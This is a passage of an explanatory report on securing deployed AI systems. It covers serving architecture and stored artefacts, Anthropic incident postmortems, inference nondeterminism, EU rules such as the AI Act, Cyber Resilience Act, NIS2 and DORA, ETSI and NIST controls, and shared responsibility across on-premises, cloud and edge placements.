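# Security, integrity, availability and resilience of deployed AI systems on premises, in the cloud and at the edge

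## What does a deployed AI system consist of, and what has to be protected?

A deployed AI system is one that people or other machines rely on for work such as answering customers, reading X-rays or predicting when a pump will fail. Keeping it secure and resilient requires both ordinary information security and reliability engineering. The work includes keeping attackers out, keeping data and software unaltered, keeping the service reachable and being able to restore it when it breaks. Most of this work falls to the operator, the organisation that puts the system into use and keeps it running. A provider, usually another company, often supplies the model or the computers it runs on. Accidents matter as much as attacks, because a wrong setting can disable a system as thoroughly as an intruder can.

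The model is only one part of what needs protecting. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, uses "model" only for a neural network and its parameters. Its term "AI system" covers every technical component of the application around the model, including the user interface, the databases and the logging.

### One request, from question to answer

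Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks the company's internal assistant whether a certain policy covers a burst pipe. The assistant uses a large language model (LLM), which generates text one fragment at a time.

The question first reaches the gateway, the entry point for all traffic. According to Modular's *What is LLM inference infrastructure*, the gateway authenticates callers, limits how many requests each may send, and routes every request to one of several running copies of the model, or replicas. The employee's login establishes who is asking (authentication) and what that person may read and do (authorisation). Authorisation is important here because the assistant will search the firm's documents, and ANSSI warns that its answers must respect the access restrictions of the person asking. An input filter may also screen the question for malicious instructions.

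This policy was probably not in the model's training data, so the system looks it up using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Securing RAG* (2025) describes an offline process, run in advance, that cuts documents into chunks, computes an embedding for each (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the results. When the question arrives, a retriever finds the closest matches, and the application combines them with the question, the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

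This assembled text goes to the serving software, the programs that load and run a model, queue requests and return answers. vLLM is a widely used example. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a serving engine as a long-running process that loads the model into the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU) once, at startup, and then answers requests. When there are several replicas, a scheduler has to pick one for each request. In a setup that Intel documents, the scheduler compares the replicas' queues, memory use and load, and returns the address of the best candidate to the gateway.

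Inference means running a trained model on new input. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides it into stages. An ordinary processor first splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model works with. In the "prefill" stage, a GPU or other accelerator chip processes all of those tokens, produces the first token of the answer and stores its intermediate results in a key-value cache. In the "decode" stage, the accelerator generates one further token per pass, using the previous token as input and extending the cache. The ordinary processor then turns the generated tokens back into words.

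An output filter checks the answer, for instance for personal data, before the employee sees it. All along the route the system writes logs.

Some systems add steps to this route. An AI agent can call tools, such as a claims database or an email program, read the results and run the model again, perhaps dozens of times for one request. Other systems have no chat window. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has drafted security controls for use cases that include predictive maintenance, in which a model analyses sensor data, predicts equipment failures and triggers work orders. That system has no conversation to filter, but it still has weights, input data, software and a business process that depends on its output to protect.

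### The files behind the request

Each of these steps depends on artefacts, the stored files without which the system would not run or would run differently.

| Artefact | What it contains | What an unnoticed change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, determine what it outputs | Shift the answers in ways that nobody can read off the file |
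| Code libraries | Outside software that the application and serving software call | Run flawed or malicious code with the system's own access rights |
| Container images | Programs packaged with everything they need to run | Carry one fault into every replica that starts from the image |
| System prompt and configuration | Standing instructions, and settings such as numerical precision | Alter behaviour while the weights stay identical |
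| Retrieval index | Document chunks and their embeddings | Make a sound model answer from false or outdated text |
| Logs | Requests, answers, errors and administrators' actions | Leave investigators unable to reconstruct an incident |

The weights usually get the most protection. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies from five countries, singles them out because they embody the computing power, training data and research that went into the model. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all three. ANSSI adds that knowing the weights can help an attacker plan further attacks.

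A system prompt is far smaller than a model's weights, but changing it can make the system perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction limiting the length of replies to its coding agent's system prompt, without changing the model's weights. Weeks of internal testing of the agent, Claude Code, had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

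### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience

Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the system's data, including users' questions and the model's weights. The insurer's assistant would breach confidentiality if it quoted a colleague's medical claim to an employee who had no right to see it. This could happen even if the model worked correctly, because the fault could be in the retrieval step.

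Integrity means that data, software and model are complete and unaltered except by authorised change. In one of ANSSI's attack scenarios, an intruder destroys it by reaching the development environment and editing the model's parameters. Accidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts that in August 2025 the company's engineers deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, and a few users who had asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. The company had authorised the change but did not intend its effect. ANSSI defines integrity as protection against unexpected changes in behaviour, which fits this case better than a definition based only on whether the change was authorised.

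Availability is the share of time in which the system answers correctly and soon enough to be useful. This is stricter than the usual measure of uptime, because a server that promptly returns nonsense counts as down. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If a flood of very long prompts fills the accelerators' memory and other users' requests time out, the system has lost availability, whether the prompts came from an attacker or a badly written script.

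Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a failure or attack and to recover afterwards. The same Anthropic postmortem describes a slow recovery. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, 16% in the worst hour. The service stayed up throughout, but Anthropic did not deploy a fix until 4 September, thirty days after the error began.

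Operators set two numerical targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest that an outage may last. The recovery point objective is the most recent data that the organisation can tolerate losing, measured as a period of time. If the insurer backs up its retrieval index at two each morning and the storage fails at five in the afternoon, it loses fifteen hours of new documents from the index. To meet a recovery point objective of four hours, it would have to back up the index at least every four hours.

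The artefacts need different recovery targets. Weights change only when the operator installs a new release, so one verified copy per release is enough, whereas logs and conversations change every second. Weights have more effect on recovery time because they are large. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, which takes a little over two minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second and about three hours over a 100-megabit line. NSA advises operators to prepare automated rollback to the last known good state, which is a stored, verified version of the whole system. Verification is essential because a fault that went unnoticed for a month is also in the last month's backups.

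### On premises, in the cloud and at the edge

A system runs on premises when the operator houses and administers the hardware. It runs in the cloud when a provider does this and the operator connects over a network. The operator may rent computing power in the cloud and load its own model weights, or send queries to the provider's model without access to its weights. Edge systems run on or near the device where the data arises, often outside a guarded building. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, lists phones, industrial controllers, vehicles, drones and medical diagnostic devices among its examples of edge devices.

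Few real systems fit one category. The Canadian agency says edge AI is often hybrid. The device makes its own decisions but relies on a cloud for model updates, monitoring data or a backup if the normal system fails. A camera that inspects parts on a factory line can keep working through a network failure, but it will miss a security update released that day. If the update server distributes a bad model, every camera may receive it, even if the factory is physically secure. ANSSI describes another mixture, in which an organisation trains a model in a public cloud and runs it on its own premises.

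One model can also run in several environments at once. Anthropic serves Claude through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three families of chips. The routing error of August 2025 reached all three services, but at its peak it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, 0.18% on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. An operator therefore needs to record each component's environment separately. The environment also affects who is responsible for securing the component.

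### How AI differs from ordinary software

ANSSI treats a generative AI system first as a standard business application, with the same security baseline as any other. Stolen passwords, unpatched servers and expired certificates do the same damage to it as to other applications. It also differs from them in four ways.

The most basic difference from ordinary software is that an AI model's behaviour is determined by a large, opaque file of weights. A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary program refused a claim can find the rule in the code, and a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. Comparing two versions of a model's weights shows billions of changed numbers but doesn't explain their effect. Operators can check that a file is the one they approved, but to learn what it does they mostly have to run it and test the results.

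Corrupt data often crashes an ordinary program, but a damaged language model may go on producing fluent text, which makes testing harder. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters and sorted the corrupted answers by type. At low error rates, most were grammatical but illogical. Gibberish became dominant only as the damage grew, and on programming tasks the switch was abrupt, at around one flipped bit per billion. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight contains 112 billion bits, so that threshold corresponds to roughly a hundred flips. A monitor that looks for gibberish would therefore detect only the heavier damage.

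In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang and colleagues traced how a single wrong token, fed back into the model, can distort the rest of the answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports 4,000 fault-injection runs on each of several models, with abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs after one fault and 85.6% after eight. These experiments measure the effects of faults, not how often hardware produces them. Software faults can be just as hard to notice. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in 2025 had missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

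Inference also needs scarce hardware. The weights must fit into accelerator memory, and the largest models do not fit on one chip; Anthropic spreads its own over tens of chips or more. Every request then needs memory for its key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) works through a model of the Llama-3.1-70B type. For each token the cache stores a key and a value in each of 80 layers, with 8 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number:

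2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A request with 32,768 tokens of context thus takes about 10 GiB of memory, and a hundred such requests at once take nearly 1 TiB, enough to fill more than a dozen 80-gigabyte accelerators before counting the weights. Almost any rented machine can replace a failed web server, but a replacement for a large model needs many chips of particular types that nobody else is using. This is much less of a problem for smaller models. Huang and colleagues note that a single Nvidia A100 can serve a model of about 20 billion parameters.

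The last difference is that the same input may give different outputs. Part of this variation is deliberate, since most systems draw each token at random from the model's probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the draw, so that the model always emits the highest-scoring token, but the outputs can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

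The answers vary because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Serving software processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26.

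This effect changes few individual tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's output for inputs run alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at only 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two leading candidates were nearly tied. However, long answers include many such steps. The effect can also disappear at some input lengths. On one chip, batching changed the scores at about 54% of steps for 384-token inputs in batches of 8 or 16, but at none for 512-token inputs. An operator who tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

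Hardware can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the accuracy of one reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of GPUs and the batch size, even without random sampling. An operator who moves approved weights to a backup site with different chips therefore cannot assume the old test results still hold.

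In an agent, a small difference in wording can become a different action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message twice, asking a clarifying question in one run and recommending escalation to a human in the other. Fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same action, because the databases and web pages the agent consults may have changed. To replay an incident, investigators need the exact context the model received, along with the retrieved documents and tool results, which they will have only if the operator logged them at the time.

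## Which laws and standards set the requirements?

The insurer with the internal assistant must meet some security requirements by law and can choose whether to meet others. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can fine those who break it. A technical standard becomes compulsory only when a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

EU law uses harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may instead prove compliance in another way. The Commission calls these standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", because companies use them to learn what to do and authorities to learn what to check.

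| Rules | Legal force | Who has to act | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and cloud computing | National laws due since October 2024 |
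| DORA | Binding | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Since 17 January 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Published December 2025 |
| NIST control overlays | Guidelines, still in draft | Organisations that use or develop AI | Final versions planned for 2027 |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its strictest technical rules for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or pricing health insurance (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are products that already need an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or because they help keep such products safe (Annex I). The insurer's assistant only looks up policy terms, so it probably falls into neither group.

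This classification depends partly on the consequences of a failure. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a system that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that schedules pump maintenance to reduce costs would therefore be excluded, unless its failure could let a pressurised pump burst beside workers.

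The Act requires the "provider" to comply, which it defines as whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. An operator that builds a high-risk system for its own use is therefore also a provider.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy level, and the metric used, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum, but a hospital that buys an AI system that reads X-rays can compare the declared figure with its own results.

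Robustness covers accidents and requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside it or in its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this but can choose which ones. Redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, is only one way robustness "may" be achieved, so running a system on a single server does not automatically break the law.

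Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A maintenance model can create such a loop if staff replace every pump it flags. The pumps are replaced before they can fail, so the new data cannot show which warnings were false.

For cybersecurity, the system has to resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must be able to prevent, detect and respond to several attacks specific to AI:

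- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting training data

Article 15 does not contain the word "availability". A provider could treat an outage as one of the "faults" under robustness, but the article specifies no uptime or recovery time, so the hospital could not use it to determine how long its X-ray reader may stay down.

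These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists both new dates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

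The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for them, missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Parliament and Council also blamed slow progress in setting up national authorities.

A further exemption covers high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date. Article 15 applies to them only after a significant change to their design. The exemption covers the whole type and model, including units sold later. A CV-screening product that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private companies for years without meeting Article 15, which gives its maker a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

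The Omnibus also exempted industrial machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA add

Three other EU laws cover AI systems, although they were not written for them. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, NIS2 regulates organisations in important sectors, and DORA regulates the financial sector.

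The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software on the EU market, including a factory camera with a built-in model. The act's recitals, on the EU law database EUR-Lex, extend the manufacturer's duty to any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. If the camera sends difficult images to its manufacturer's server to be analysed again, the manufacturer must also secure the processing on that server. A cloud service from an unrelated company falls under NIS2 instead.

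This law is more explicit about availability than Article 15. Annex I, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, requires manufacturers to protect the availability of a product's essential and basic functions, "also after an incident". That includes resilience against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes some AI systems and some of the software they run on. It does not cover the X-ray reader, because medical devices have their own security rules. Open-source software is excluded if its makers earn no money from it, even when thousands of companies run their models on it. The act covers only products supplied commercially, so it also excludes an assistant that the insurer writes for its own staff.

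Some products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1–12)*), a high-risk AI system satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its manufacturer shows this in the declaration of conformity. The manufacturer must still demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately, such as by showing how a camera copes with a failed sensor.

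The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and it applies in general from 11 December 2027 (ComplexDiscovery, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says products already on the market by the later date are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty still covers these products, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product.

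NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to turn it into national law. It covers healthcare, cloud providers and public administration, among others, according to the Council of the European Union. Covered entities must take "appropriate and proportionate" technical, operational and organisational measures. Article 21 lists the minimum measures, which include incident handling, backups, disaster recovery and supplier security.

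NIS2's duties cover all the network and information systems that an organisation uses to provide its services, so they apply to AI systems without singling them out. If a hospital depends on a model to sort urgent scans, the hospital's plans should cover the model's backups and suppliers. The directive also takes an "all-hazards" approach, so a power cut or a wrong setting that takes the model offline is an incident, just as an attack would be. For a significant incident, the organisation has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

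DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, replaces NIS2's risk-management and reporting rules for financial firms. It is the law that affects the insurer most directly, and its recovery requirements are the most concrete of the four. The insurer must set a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for each function, taking into account how critical it is. The insurer must also keep backups, check the integrity of data after restoring it, and test its continuity and recovery plans at least once a year.

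DORA also regulates the technology services that the insurer buys, and its definition of these is broad enough to include a model reached over the internet. The insurer must keep a register of such contracts. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must contain precise performance targets, and the insurer needs a plan for leaving the provider without interrupting its own business. DORA does not set the targets itself, so they can differ between systems. An assistant that staff use to look up policy terms might have a recovery time of two days, while a model that approves payments might need to be restored within an hour.

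### ETSI EN 304 223

These laws contain little detail about weights, prompts or training data. For that detail, an operator can turn to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. It covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. It is separate from the AI Act's harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write.

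The standard has 13 principles, which ETSI divides into 72 numbered provisions. In ETSI's drafting rules "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Since the whole standard is voluntary, a "shall" binds only an organisation that claims to conform or has promised to in a contract. A count of the provisions shows where ETSI requires and where it only recommends:

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
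|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Train staff about AI threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Inform and support users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Supply security updates; monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
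| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs or watch for gradual changes in performance. An operator could therefore conform to the standard and still miss a slow decline in quality like the one Anthropic overlooked in 2025. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, an audit log of changes to the system prompt.

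The provisions on recovery also mix requirements ("shall") with recommendations ("should"). Under 5.2.1-3, operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems. Under 5.2.1-3.1, they should make sure they can restore a known good state. Provision 5.2.2-5 is stricter and requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain both an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system.

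An untested plan therefore does not conform. However, an operator could test a plan that only restarts the servers, without having verified a stored copy of the weights, the system prompt and the retrieval index. ETSI does not specify how often to run the test or what result counts as a pass. Provision 5.2.1-3 also mentions only attacks, although an operator would restore a retrieval index in much the same way if a faulty script had overwritten it as if an intruder had poisoned it. Accidents come under provision 5.1.2-2, which requires a design that withstands "unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

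ETSI's Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so an operator cannot rely on the scores in a model's launch announcement. The rule is sensible because a model's accuracy can vary with the number and type of chips it runs on. But ETSI does not require the operator to test on the hardware it will use in production, and sets no passing score.

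Under provision 5.2.4-1.2, developers shall publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one bit of the file produces a different code. An operator that downloads 140 gigabytes of weights can calculate the hash itself and compare it with the developer's. A customer who only sends queries to a provider's model cannot make this check, because they never receive the file.

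The standard sets no numerical targets for availability, such as an uptime percentage, a maximum recovery time or a limit on data loss. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators choose controls based partly on cost and their own risk tolerance. Provision 5.2.2-2 gives the example of limiting how fast customers may query a model, but the purpose is to stop attackers from copying or poisoning the model, not to keep the service available to other customers.

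ETSI also makes almost no distinction between environments. Only provision 5.2.2-6 names a place where the model runs, recommending that contracts with cloud companies support compliance with the other infrastructure requirements. ETSI has no equivalent provision for a server room that the operator runs itself or for a device that a passer-by could open. An operator has to work out those differences in its own threat analysis or take them from guidance such as Canada's on edge devices.

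### NIST's control overlays

In the United States, NIST is starting from a much longer list, SP 800-53, which contains more than a thousand security and privacy controls. Federal agencies have to use this catalogue, and other organisations may. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Since no system needs every control, NIST also publishes baselines, preselected sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

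An overlay adapts such a selection to a particular technology or situation. NIST explained its method for AI in the January 2026 outline that also contains the predictive-maintenance use case. The agency takes known attacks on AI from an existing NIST taxonomy and matches them to controls in the catalogue. It then sets aside what an organisation should already have in place if, as NIST assumes, it has implemented the moderate baseline. Finally, NIST tailors the remaining controls to the use case by filling in blanks, changing the wording or adding explanations.

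For example, control SC-05 covers protection against denial-of-service attacks in general, and the "enhancement" SC-05(03) adds detection and monitoring. The moderate baseline does not include this enhancement, so the overlay adds it while the model is in use and during maintenance. The outline assumes that the organisation's ordinary IT services already protect against floods of traffic.

Under the added guidance, operators should protect the model itself against uncontrolled queries, corrupting data and altered inputs that affect its performance. They should also monitor for activity outside the known limits and treat such activity as a possible attack that calls for notifications and an incident response. NIST leaves the organisation to set the limits.

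A key aim of this NIST control is to prevent a "self-inflicted DoS", in which uncontrolled rounds of updating the model, rather than an attacker, use up the system's capacity. The maintenance predictor could cause one because it learns from the repairs that turn out to be necessary. If a faulty script started a new training run after every work order, the predictor might have no computing power left for predictions.

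This part of the outline still looks unfinished. It links SC-05(03) to attack NISTAML.031, which also appears under the control for preventing data theft, but not to any attack on availability.

The outline covers 11 controls, six of which go beyond the moderate baseline. It adds explanation to all 11 without changing their required wording, and it fills in only one blank, the schedule for vulnerability scanning. Scans should take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and otherwise at intervals the organisation chooses.

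The 11 examples and the longer list of candidates include none of SP 800-53's contingency planning controls, which cover backups, alternative sites and recovery. This is probably because the moderate baseline already contains the most important ones. However, a general control on backups does not mention storing the serving software's settings with the weights, or checking that the backup site has suitable chips. NIST describes its list as incomplete, so later drafts may add contingency planning controls.

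NIST is behind schedule. It planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June 2026), but in October the January outline was still the latest draft listed on its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. On 20 October 2026, NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name and the abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use the new term. The outline keeps the old name because NIST has not altered its earlier documents.

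NIST is also preparing a broader document, the Cyber AI Profile. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) arranges the profile's advice under the six functions of NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The advice covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. The profile helps an organisation decide which outcomes to put first, and the overlays offer specific controls for reaching them.

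The December 2025 text of the profile is also still only a preliminary draft. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project is now called, NIST is still reviewing the comments and will use them to write the first full public draft.

### Flexible requirements and the problem of auditing them

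Most of these rules let the organisation decide how much protection to provide. This makes sense because a factory camera, an X-ray reader and an insurer's assistant need different levels of protection. An availability target of 99.9% would probably satisfy the insurer's staff but might be too low for an emergency department. A target strict enough for the hospital would make the insurer pay for spare accelerators it does not need. Detailed technical rules would also go out of date quickly, because models and the attacks on them change faster than legislation.

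Critics object that such wording cannot be audited. The AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act does not clearly define the three terms in Article 15's title. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose AI models. Two auditors could disagree about whether the same single-server system is "as resilient as possible", and nothing in Article 15 would settle the disagreement.

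This is more serious because, for every use in Annex III except biometrics, providers currently judge for themselves whether their protection is "appropriate". Biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a check by an outside body before they go on the market.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* proposes turning the article's requirements into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. An auditor can answer these questions, but the answers show only that a test took place, so a system that performed badly in a well-documented test would still get a "yes".

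Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for the products in Annex I. It would not have needed to if companies and authorities could have worked from the wording of Article 15 alone. The delay therefore supports the critics, who are right that the present texts do not allow an auditor to judge whether protection is adequate. It would go too far to say that nothing is checkable, since an auditor can easily find out whether a recovery plan exists, when the operator last tested it and whether a file matches its published hash.

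DORA gives firms flexibility but still allows auditing. A firm chooses its own recovery targets, but it has to write them down and test its plans every year. If an insurer sets a recovery time of four hours and recovery takes six in the test, it has missed its target, and this is clear without having to define "resilient". However, a firm can make the test easy to pass by setting a target of three days. A supervisor then has to judge whether three days is reasonable for that function, which is a narrower question than whether a whole system is resilient enough.

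An operator outside the financial sector can apply the same method to ETSI's provision on recovery plans. It would record which versions of the weights, prompt and retrieval index it will restore, on which hardware and within what time, and how often it will rehearse the recovery. ETSI requires only that a tested plan exists, so the operator has to set these details itself or take them from its customers' contracts.

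## Who is responsible for what on premises, in the cloud and at the edge?

When an operator outsources an AI system, the provider takes over controls such as patching servers and restoring model weights, but the operator remains responsible for the result. For example, a plant that buys pump-failure predictions from a cloud provider only sends sensor readings and receives predictions, so it cannot carry out those controls itself. If a wrong prediction lets a pump seize, the plant still loses production, and staff near the pump may be hurt.

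This division is usually called shared responsibility. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, published in May 2026 by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, distinguishes the "responsible" party, which does the work, from the "accountable" party, which answers for whether it gets done. For managing user identities and access, the framework makes the cloud provider responsible and the organisation that uses the system accountable. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, because without named owners the teams in an incident tend to blame each other instead of fixing the fault.

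CoSAI makes providers accountable for some components, including the computing infrastructure. A provider therefore has to repair a failed server, but CoSAI leaves liability for the consequences to laws and contracts. It cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline refused to honour what its chatbot had told him about bereavement fares. A plant might likewise be liable to an injured worker, even if it recovers money from its provider.

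The pump example builds on the predictive-maintenance use case in NIST's draft outline, which covers a model on the plant's own premises and a third party's model in the cloud. NIST does not consider the edge, but a plant could also run the model on a gateway, a small computer beside the pump that collects its readings. Where the model runs affects security because the security of an AI system is "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure it runs on, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*.

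### One company can hold several roles

ETSI divides the people and companies around an AI system into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. End-users work with the system, and "affected entities" need not interact with it. The plant is a system operator whether the model runs on premises, in the cloud or at the edge, and is also the data custodian for its sensor readings. If it retrains the model on its own repair records, it also becomes a developer.

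ETSI also counts a contractor that deploys a model for another business as a system operator. The plant and its contractor can therefore both hold that role for the same server. When ETSI requires system operators to keep logs, each company may assume the other is doing it, so their contract has to specify which one is responsible for the logs.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides the work differently in its AI Controls Matrix, which has separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud service providers, AI customers and "orchestrated service providers". The last of these run platforms that integrate and govern models for businesses, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026). Version 1.1 of the matrix, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains,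 according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

A plant that sends readings to a provider's model appears to be an AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) marks 10 of the 13 model security controls "Not Applicable" to that role. It marks model hardening this way because the customer neither trains the model nor has access to it. Under the other three controls, customers should demand evidence of integrity checks, define service levels, and decide how much risk to accept from open-weight models.

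One of the ten exempted controls is continuous monitoring of the model's performance. A plant that took this exemption literally would make a serious mistake, because the provider sees the readings and its own predictions, but only the plant's mechanics know whether the bearing they removed was worn. Elsewhere, the same guidelines do tell customers to check the quality of outputs. The Alliance assigns the monitoring control to model providers and application providers, and the plant may well be one of these. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.0.3 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describes application providers as those who build end-user applications on top of models. A plant that writes its own program to send readings and create work orders fits this description, so it should follow the guidance for both customers and application providers.

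If the plant runs and retrains the model itself, it also does the work of a model provider, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines as a party that develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones. The plant is then responsible for scanning model files, verifying signatures and securing the training pipeline.

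The plant keeps some responsibilities wherever the model runs. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for raw input in every type of cloud service, and a loose vibration sensor will spoil the predictions whether the model is on premises, in the cloud or at the edge. The plant also decides what the model may do in its maintenance database. NIST suggests giving training pipelines and inference services separate identities, each limited to the data and computing resources it needs. For example, the plant could let the inference service open work orders but not close them.

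### The three placements compared

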